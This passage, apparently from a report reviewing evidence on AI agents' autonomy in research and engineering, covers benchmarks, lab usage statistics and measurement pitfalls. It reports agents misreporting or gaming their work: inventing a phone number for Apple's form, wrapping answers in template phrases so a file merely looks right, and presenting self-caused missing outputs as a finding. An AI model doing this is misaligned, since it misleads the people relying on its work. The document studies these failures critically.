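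Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with an average score of 24.0, followed by GPT-5 (12.0), GLM-4.5 (11.9) and Kimi-K2 (5.4). Wu and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4 a hint describing the published solution. They expected an experienced researcher with this hint to get about 80% of the score.

| Area | GPT-5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4 with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 8.4 | 25.5 | 15.2 |
| Filtering data | 9.0 | 30.9 | 16.9 |
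| Augmenting data | 0.0 | 22.7 | 1.0 |
| Designing a loss | 0.0 | 13.0 | 22.7 |
| Designing a reward | 0.0 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Building a scaffold | 60.1 | 36.6 | 21.0 |
| Weighted average | 12.0 | 24.0 | 13.9 |

Agents generally scored lower on designing losses and rewards than on working with data. A slightly wrong loss function can ruin the whole training run, as the capped loss does without a warm-up, whereas a few bad examples in a dataset do little harm.

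The hint helped with losses and rewards but lowered the average. Wu and colleagues think the agent tried to copy a solution it couldn't implement, whereas without the hint it had chosen simpler methods that worked. ResearchGym, which also tested 2025 models, had similar results with hints. In one run the agent described the published method correctly, but its program never generated any of the data the method depended on, and it scored 71, compared with 4,101 for the original.

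The InnovatorBench logs show some agents misusing time and computing power. One agent had 21 hours left but stopped a training run that needed about 10 hours, so that it could look for something faster. Another started a model on one graphics processor and left it running. 55 steps later, it launched a training job that needed the whole machine, and the job ran out of memory.

Wu and colleagues also describe agents relying on templates. One agent had to add worked reasoning to science questions to train a model. After failing to generate real reasoning, it wrote a script that wrapped every answer in the same stock phrases about identifying the key information and applying the relevant principles. The file had the right format but was useless for teaching a model to reason.

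### Narrowing the claim instead of changing the approach

Suppose the capped loss runs correctly but gives no overall improvement. The bird agent might notice a gain on the 12 species with the most photographs and write a paper about those. The paper could be honest and correct, but the person who asked for a better way to train with wrong labels still wouldn't have one. With half the budget left, a researcher would more likely drop the cap and try to find the mislabelled photographs.

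Lee and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in 34 of the 64 logs they read. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol saw that its method for modelling materials did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it had also missed its efficiency target and done worse on all three new materials. The agent then wrote the paper around these results and checked that its records were complete. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the agents in the shadow evaluations could have handed the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but rarely did so.

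Agents seem to have more trouble acting on a problem than noticing it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence behind the correct answers in a set of research tasks. The Claude agents still gave the original answers often enough to earn 77% of the credit, sometimes right after reporting that the data didn't support an answer. When the study reversed the evidence, agents followed it in only 61% of runs.

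*TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents and people changed direction in seven Kaggle competitions. It used 430 human histories and counted a pivot whenever an edit changed the model type, data representation, objective or validation method. People pivoted in 25% of their edits, Codex in 9%, and MLEvolve, a search system, in 58%. Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini.

Agents can also change direction too often. After a human changed direction, the next few edits improved the score more often than they lowered it, while after MLEvolve did so, the gains and losses cancelled out. The best human competitors went back to an earlier approach in 9% of the versions where this was possible, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex went back once in all its runs, and MLEvolve never did.

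The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had 12 hours and a small model, while people worked over days or weeks. People could also see from their competition score whether a change of direction had helped, and an open research question provides no such score. Still, the result suggests that simply telling agents to "pivot sooner" is unpromising, because it could make an agent like Codex behave like MLEvolve.

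### Which remedies have worked

Giving agents more time has helped little. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each ResearchGym task another 12 hours and $10, but the agents spent much of it on retries and did not improve their results. Lee and colleagues' agents still fell short with the highest reasoning setting and repeated relaunches, and each agent's longer runs met no more of the criteria than its shorter ones. Those runs were on different papers, though, and the harder papers may have taken longer. Extra reasoning between experiments looked more useful in TasteVal, but the result was uncertain.

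Specific instructions did better. Yan and colleagues wrote a planning prompt of about a thousand tokens, based on what good human competitors do, and repeated it to Codex every 30 minutes. Its instructions included validating on several splits of the data and avoiding endless small adjustments. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions, and any changes in the other two were within noise. Repeating a prompt without the planning advice did not improve scores. The planning prompt changed habits that can be written as a checklist, but Codex's overall way of working remained unlike a person's.

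Auditing has the strongest measured effect, though on a narrower problem. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. An auditor using GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had access to the project's records and 0.268 when it saw only the report. In a separate test, people had an hour to find errors planted in a paper. Those with an audit agent found 3.5 on average, and those with only the paper and code found 0.25, but each group had only four people.

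Most of this evidence measures how well auditors detect false reports. A silent error corrupts the record itself, so an auditor comparing the write-up with the record would find that they agree. The leaked protein data shows that an audit can catch such an error, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

Reviewing subagents have a mixed record. In the shadow evaluations, they raised many of the right objections, but neither agent started again in response. Criticism can also do harm if the agent simply obeys it. In *Agon*, an agent kept adjusting its idea to satisfy objections it had not checked, until only a safe and uninteresting proposal was left.

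Fresh restarts are the least tested remedy. There is good reason to expect them to help, because Sinha and colleagues found that many models make more mistakes when their earlier errors remain in their context. But a fresh agent may repeat a failed approach. Yan and colleagues, whose results suggest that agents already make too little use of their own history, propose giving them a searchable record of earlier attempts, so that an agent could start afresh and still look up what had failed.

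## Agents on real projects and in laboratory research

Most of the agents described so far worked in environments that researchers built for testing. On a real project, an agent also has to deal with accounts, forms, clients and systems that other people depend on. The evidence from such projects ranges from detailed reports on a single job to statistics on the everyday work that staff at AI companies give to agents.

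### A simple iPhone app

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were mainly interested in the steps after programming, which coding benchmarks leave out. The agent had to sign the app with the right certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, prepare screenshots, fill in Apple's questionnaires and answer any objections from Apple's reviewers.

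The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, the same scaffold as in the shadow evaluations. It had a virtual Mac, an email address, and accounts with Apple and the code-hosting site GitHub. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 of model use. Kapoor and colleagues also did two dry runs, which exposed faults they could fix before the real attempt.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it is now in the App Store.

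People intervened five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or to a crash in the scaffold. For example, Apple's software blocks programs from answering its two-factor login prompts. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details it had received earlier. After asking for help, it found a stored key in the expected place and carried on without logging in.

Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth intervention against the agent. That makes sense for measuring what agents can do, since an agent can't do anything about Apple's rules. But all five interventions were outside help, so the app falls just short of an unassisted success.

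The project cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took only $25, and the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision. The checks initially cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the cost to $3 an hour. The agent managed its budget better than those in the shadow evaluations did, though Kapoor and colleagues think changes to the scaffold could have made the checks far cheaper.

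The log also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction, instead of asking for a real one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent the number. Apple approved the app anyway, so the outcome alone hid this problem. Apple also let through a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors, so its approval is only a rough check on quality.

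The app works, so it is a successful prototype, but a breathing exercise app is easy to build. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run did not test whether the agent could respond to criticism. A single run can show that a task is possible, but not how often the agent would succeed.

### A C compiler from sixteen agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the C programming language. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9, the core of an operating system, for three families of processors.

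The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, built the setup they needed. A coding agent normally stops at the end of a session and waits for a person, so Carlini wrote a short script that kept starting new sessions and logged each one. According to the blog post *Link* (sahilds1, 2026), he also had to design the tests, working environment and feedback that let 16 agents change the same code without him. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) rightly qualifies the claim that no human intervened.

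Carlini's choice of project also helped. The C language has a published definition, and a new compiler can be tried on plenty of C software. If Linux doesn't build, the agents can use that failure as a sign that more work is needed, much as an agent in MirrorCode can use a failed test. For a new idea, someone would first have to work out what to test.

Opinions of the compiler depend on what people compare it with. Kapoor and colleagues report that enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering compressed into days, while critics saw a program well below what a competent compiler engineer would write. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, likening it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might produce. The compiler also has gaps that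 Carlini could not close. For example, it can't compile 16-bit code for x86 processors, the type in most PCs.

A compiler that can build Linux does more than a prototype needs to. But textbooks have explained how to write a C compiler for decades, and the models had very probably been trained on some of them. The project is therefore strong evidence that agents can sustain a large engineering project when someone else has supplied the tests, but weak evidence that they can develop a new idea.

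Projects like this are also hard to generalise from. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed other such projects and found that human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded. Lattner could examine the compiler's code himself, but in many of the other projects the only account came from the people who ran the experiment, who presumably have less reason to write up a failure.

### Freelance work at a professional standard

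*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It covers enough of them to give a success rate, which is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high reasoning setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, according to a reader's comment under Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026). If so, the best agent's total rose from about six acceptable projects to about 99 in just over a year.

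According to the same comment, the early agents' work was below professional standard in 45.6% of their failures and incomplete or malformed in another 35.7%. Missing or damaged files are easy to notice, so a more careful agent could fix many of those faults by itself. Work that is complete but not good enough is harder to fix, because the agent has to recognise that it falls short.

A prototype doesn't need to meet the standard of paid professional work, so Fable 5.2's work on some of the 59% of projects where it fell short might still have been good enough to try out an idea. But the client had already decided what to make and written a brief, so the index measures how well agents carry out other people's ideas. It covers a wider range of work than the coding benchmarks do.

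### Why 65% of a rubric is not a finished job

Hong and colleagues tested agents on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. Their rubrics contain the same requirements an employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% means Epoch AI could hand the task over to an agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the six models, each averaging 65%.

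That doesn't mean the agents finished 65% of the tasks, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or revised every one of these submissions if it had come from a colleague. The agents may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

A partly correct result also saves less time than its score suggests, because a person has to find the mistakes before fixing them. Suppose a task takes an employee ten hours and the agent's version scores 65%. If checking that version takes three hours and repairing it takes four, the agent has saved three hours, or 30%. If the agent failed to compare two methods fairly, the employee may have to repeat the whole experiment.

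In a task close to prototyping, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The bird agent might make the same mistake by reporting that classifiers can't learn from mislabelled photographs when a cap it had set itself had stopped the training.

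Agents did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to learn from, it crammed in so much information that the result was hard to read. A human designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

The 65% average probably understates how much of Epoch AI's work agents can do, because the evaluation excludes making basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed that task because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. When Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The average also comes from one small organisation whose work is mostly research and writing.

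### How OpenAI measures its researchers' agents

OpenAI has far more data on agents in everyday research. It published two reports titled *Research acceleration* in 2026, the first in September and the second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", in November. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

These people now routinely use agents in their work. By October, the agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time measures only how much the agents were used, so OpenAI also tried to measure how often they succeeded.

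OpenAI judged the outcomes of delegated work with an AI agent it calls an agentic classifier. Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to find out why training with the capped loss stalls. The classifier might look for a later training run that used the agent's fix and check whether the loss then fell. In the September report, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain because it could not find such evidence.

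OpenAI then grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Nobody did the tasks by hand to check the estimates, whereas METR pays professionals to attempt many of the tasks behind its time horizons. If the estimates tend to be too high, some of the "two-to-four-hour" tasks would have taken a person less than two hours. If this bias changed over time, it could also look like a change in ability.

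EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November estimates of unassisted success.

| Tasks | Period in 2026 | Finished without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
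| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

The kind of work made more difference than the length of the task. The low figure for code that runs models is surprising, since Opus 5.5 wrote software for much the same purpose in Singularity-Bench and outperformed a widely used program. One likely reason is that OpenAI's code has to fit into a large system that is already serving customers, whereas a benchmark lets the agent optimise a single measure. Monitoring may also be easier to do successfully, because an agent that watches a training run in which nothing goes wrong has probably succeeded without having to solve anything.

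In its September report, OpenAI found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If agents completed 60 out of 100 such tasks and a person stepped in on 35 of those 60, the success rate would be 60%, but agents would have completed only 25% of the tasks without help. The September and November figures cover different months and use different methods, so they can't be combined to give a total success rate for October.

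A researcher watching an agent may intervene even when it isn't stuck, either to correct a small mistake that the agent would have found an hour later or to add a request they forgot to include. Still, OpenAI concluded that agents needed significant human steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks.

In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the system works under human direction, the announcement isn't evidence that agents can do such tasks alone. If agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone in October, they probably finished a smaller share of tasks that take days.

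### Fewer requests for help, but the same complaints about judgement

Some of the best evidence in OpenAI's reports is how often researchers asked other people for help, which doesn't depend on the classifier. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

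This suggests that agents are good at local debugging in a real, complicated system, because researchers would presumably go back to asking colleagues if the agents' repairs didn't work. It provides no evidence about silent errors, though, because someone who doesn't know that a result is wrong has no reason to ask for help.

There is less sign of agents taking over decisions. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents wrote up to August, and the researchers interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents may therefore have started to contribute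 ideas, though "helped" could mean anything from proposing an original idea to providing a useful analysis of someone else's.

Researchers find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. This result doesn't show how much the agents can do alone, because a tool that needs constant supervision can still be that valuable.

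### What people choose to delegate

The 46% is the unassisted success rate for tasks of two to four hours that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate to agents. The rate for all research tasks of that length would probably be lower, because researchers delegate the tasks they think agents can do, or at least the ones worth trying. For example, a researcher who expects an agent to choose a poor research question will choose the question themselves, and that task isn't counted.

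Changes in what people delegate can raise the average success rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of work, monitoring and writing the code that runs models, with success rates of 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of the tasks, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and doesn't treat the rise since March as a measure of improvement in the agents alone.

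Success rates can also hide some of agents' improvement, because people trust better agents with harder work, which lowers the rate. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a similar trend outside the company, where the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of expert work had grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

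The agents most likely improved, because success rates roughly doubled or better in both time bands while researchers were handing over more ambitious work. Scores on fixed benchmarks also rose over the same months. It is impossible to tell from these data how much of the rise in success rates came from better agents and how much from better delegation. OpenAI could find out by giving newer agents a random sample of the tasks people delegated in March and comparing their results with those of the agents available then.

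Leaving out uncertain outcomes is another source of error. Suppose that of 100 delegated tasks, 37 clearly succeeded, 43 clearly failed and 20 were unclear. The reported success rate would be 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The classifier might label work with a hidden error as unclear, or count it as a success because nobody had found the error yet.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025, and researchers with more computing power can run more experiments without any help from agents. More experiments also don't necessarily mean more progress, especially if an agent runs many variations of the same idea.

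Finally, OpenAI is reporting on a product it sells, using private records and a classifier that outsiders can't check. It did publish unflattering results, such as the 25% and its staff's complaints, so the reports are more than advertising. But independent researchers would need access to the sessions to see whether they would count the same ones as successes.

### Comparable figures from Anthropic

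In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated how far Claude had automated each kind of work, rather than counting successful requests. It used Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, Claude leads the work but still requires a human supervisor. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

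The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. The overall percentage weights each task by the human working time it represents.

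None of the work that Anthropic measured reached level 5, full autonomy. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, because OpenAI judged individual requests, while Anthropic rated whole kinds of work. If agents finish half the requests of one kind alone and need help with the rest, that kind of work isn't fully autonomous. In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. OpenAI's classifier might well count that as an unassisted success, depending on how it treats the final approval, but on Anthropic's scale a person was still supervising.

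Anthropic's figures have many of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's. Claude did the rating, the company defined the categories, and the staff decided what to give Claude. A model's ratings may also overstate its part in a project if the records contain more of what it wrote than of what people discussed in person.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not how autonomously agents worked. It estimated that the models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. There was no control group, so other causes remain possible. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and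 METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even if the estimate is right, agents could have produced the same acceleration working alone or under close supervision.

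## Problems in measuring autonomy from start to finish

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the work people did, and tests built by outside researchers often don't either. Most of these tests record what happens between the agent's first command and its last. But people also prepare the task and decide afterwards which results to keep, and studies differ in which of these contributions they count.

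### Help before, during and after a run

Some preparation is unavoidable, but it can include work that the agent would otherwise have to do. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues downloaded the code and data in advance and converted each paper into a format easier for a model to read. A model drafted the task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. Researchers can also help agents by changing the rules after pilot runs. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents in their pilot runs settle on an approach too early, so they barred agents in the main runs from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. The rule made little difference, but if it had worked, the researchers would have supplied some of the judgement that the study was meant to test.

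In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such help can matter. They asked an agent to design a benchmark of ten research tasks and revise it over ten rounds to make it as hard as possible for current models while keeping it valid. Four models then attempted the tasks, so a low score for the models in the table means the agent did well.

| Human direction before the run | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
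|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84 | 84 | 81 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 51 | 39 | 66 |

The first row comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic, so it can't be compared directly with the others. In the other two rows, the topic was judging whether authors' replies resolve their reviewers' criticisms. Detailed instructions on that topic roughly halved the scores of two models and substantially lowered those of the other two. The effect was much smaller on a second topic, where Opus 5's score fell from 91 to 84. In all of these runs, the person stepped back once the agent had started, so each would have an intervention count of zero.

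Whether help during a run counts as an intervention can depend on whether it comes from a person or the scaffold. Lee and colleagues' scaffold relaunched agents automatically. If a person had typed "continue" instead, the same help would have counted as an intervention. Kirgis and colleagues report that their agents completed all of the engineering without human help, although a person had to patch a bug in OpenClaw. Both statements are true only if repairing the scaffold isn't part of the engineering. Kapoor and colleagues likewise acknowledge that blaming the infrastructure for a crash in their iPhone app run was a judgement call.

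Suppose again that agents finish 60 of 100 tasks, 35 of them with help. The unassisted success rate of 25% is a conservative estimate of what they can do alone, because it assumes they needed help on all 35 assisted tasks. If they would have finished 15 of those anyway, they could have completed 40% of the tasks alone.

Ordinary records can't show how many interventions were necessary, because people tend to step in when a run is going badly. Comparing assisted runs with unassisted ones could even make help look harmful. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) proposes randomizing whether a person intervenes at a given point, which makes the two groups comparable. One of its measures is the effect of intervening at a single decision while interventions at all later decisions are still assigned at random. The method needs no access to the agent's internals, but whoever uses it must be willing to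 let some runs fail that a person could have saved.

After a run, people help agents by choosing which results to report. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026), the UK funding agency ARIA ran each model three times in each simulated world and reported only the best run. Selection can also happen within one run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), models could submit many answers to each task, and a task with a right-or-wrong answer counted as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the solve rate on most of the benchmarks. On medical questions, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. An agent that does this with a prototype needs someone to tell it which version to keep.

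### Once, at least once, or every time

Suppose an agent has probability $p$ of completing a task, and each attempt is independent. In $k$ attempts,

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad P(\text{success every time}) = p^k.$$

If an agent has a probability $p = 0.5$ of succeeding on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in four attempts 94% of the time and in all four 6% of the time. Researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of attempts.

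Real agents often succeed at a task once but fail when they repeat it. On the coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were one-third to one-half as high when an agent had to succeed in all three attempts as when one success was enough. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of the tasks, but its estimated chance of succeeding 20 times in a row was 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance, at 47.5%.

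An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent is reliable on some tasks or inconsistent on all of them. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task averages 50%, and so does one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. Over four attempts at a task, the first agent has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once and a 6% chance of succeeding every time, whereas the second scores 50% on both measures. GPT-6 Astra resembles the second agent. It averaged 58.3% on the business tasks and scored 46.9% when a task counted only if all 20 attempts succeeded. If it had the same 58.3% chance of success on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about once in 50,000. Much of its average therefore came from tasks it could do almost every time, and a user who knew which tasks those were could safely leave it to do them alone.

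*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common testing format, argues that pass^k is the right measure for unsupervised use. It gives the example of an agent that scores 97% on pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) but about 34% on pass^3 (success in all three). An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would be expected to get both scores if its attempts were independent, so the gap doesn't reveal any weakness beyond the 30% failure rate.

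The 70% single-attempt rate is what matters to someone who wants one prototype and won't be checking the work. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, also treat the single-attempt rate as the central practical measure. Success on every attempt matters more to a company that gives an agent the same kind of job every day and can't tolerate a failure. Success on at least one attempt is enough only where something can identify the attempt that worked. New ideas often have no such check, and if a person compares four prototypes and keeps the best one, the result depends on that person as well as the agent.

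### What a few runs can establish

When an agent fails every trial, one can still ask how high its true success rate might be. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which an unbroken string of failures would have only a 5% chance. For $n$ independent trials with no success, that means solving

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

With $n = 2$, as in the two main shadow evaluations, the upper limit on the true success rate is 78%. An agent that writes an acceptable paper three times out of four would fail twice in a row about one time in sixteen. The logs and reviews make such a high rate very implausible, but the two failures alone don't rule it out. A single success, such as the published iPhone app, is equally weak evidence because it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

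For the 135 follow-up papers in *Into the Unknown*, the formula gives an upper limit of about 2%. That is too low, because the trials aren't independent: nine agents wrote follow-ups to the same 15 papers. If one scientist set unusually strict conditions, all nine agents would probably fail on that paper for the same reason. If all nine always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 15 separate trials and the limit would be 18%. The limit is also 18% for GPT-6 Astra alone, since it made 15 attempts. That figure is more useful for judging the best agent, because the other eight agents' failures are little evidence of what it can do.

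Repeating the same tasks doesn't make up for having few of them. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty in an average success rate into two parts. For $M$ tasks with $N$ attempts at each, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{v}{N}\right),$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task and $v$ is the average variance of a single attempt. More attempts shrink only the second term.

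In an example from Milletarì and Kundu's paper, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. This gives a between-task variance of $\tau^2 = 0.0675$ and a within-task variance of $v = 0.16$. Running the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, while running it once on each of 200 tasks would reduce that to 3.4. Even unlimited attempts at the 20 tasks would leave a standard error of 5.8 points. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work of interest. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, and designers usually choose their tasks deliberately.

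A single run can be very misleading when results vary a lot. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), agents analysed data from particle physics experiments. Three sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 on the same task with identical settings scored between 8% and 89% of an expert's analysis. A tester who ran the task once could have concluded that the agent was nearly useless or nearly as good as the expert.

### When the setup hides ability

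An agent may fail because it lacks the ability, or because its scaffold, settings or budget limited it. Changing the scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an even larger effect, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Their own experiment suggests that such jumps are unusual. They ran seven models in three common coding scaffolds on repairs to real software, and repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched scaffolds and when they reran the same one. Most comparisons that swap scaffolds only once would therefore count some of this random variation as an effect of the scaffold. With 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of a dozen percentage points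 only about half the time.

Some pairings of model and scaffold did affect scores. With one model, the OpenCode scaffold scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. With a different model, it scored 14 points higher than another scaffold. Testing a new model in only one scaffold could therefore make the model look worse than it is, even though no scaffold was best overall.

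Other comparisons also find that the scaffold affects success less than the model or the task does. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), success rates varied by 16.8 points across 12 models in the same scaffold, but by 4.9 points across five scaffolds running GPT-5.5. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

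These were mostly well-defined tasks with automatic scoring, and a programmer could finish many of them in a few hours. A scaffold probably matters more on tasks that take several days, when it has to preserve the agent's plans and survive crashes, which OpenClaw had trouble doing in the shadow evaluations.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, can have a larger effect. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 by 26.3 points and that of GPT-6.2 Astra by 13.5. More effort doesn't always help, though. On the particle physics task, Opus 5.5 never scored above 11% of the expert's score at low effort, while it averaged 36%, 49% and 38% at the three higher settings. Scores varied so much between sessions that three sessions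 per setting are too few to tell which of those three is best. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that higher effort often solved more tasks in total but failed some that lower effort had solved. Some of those failures may be due to chance, as they come from a single run.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how token limits affect the scores of six models on five benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Going well beyond the usual limit added a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many fields. It added only 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on a software benchmark, where the usual limits were already high. Newer models usually scored higher at high limits, so a benchmark with an old, low limit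 may understate recent progress.

Extra attempts raised the model's score more when it was told whether its answers were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. An agent working on a new idea usually lacks this feedback, because nobody can tell it after each attempt whether the idea works.

A larger token budget also can't help an agent that stops early. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), some agents did substantially better once they could exceed the limit of 5 million tokens, but in 39 of the 60 original runs the agent had stopped voluntarily. In one of them, the agent opened a file with millions of entries, saw a shortened version and ignored the warning that it was incomplete. It concluded there were only 49 entries, answered those and declared the task finished with almost all of its budget left.

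### Comparing agents with people

Whether an agent "beats experts" depends on which experts it is compared with and the conditions they worked under. Participants in PaperBench could use AI assistants, TasteVal restricted their use, and METR's times come from people new to the project. REE had no human participants and used only existing expert solutions.

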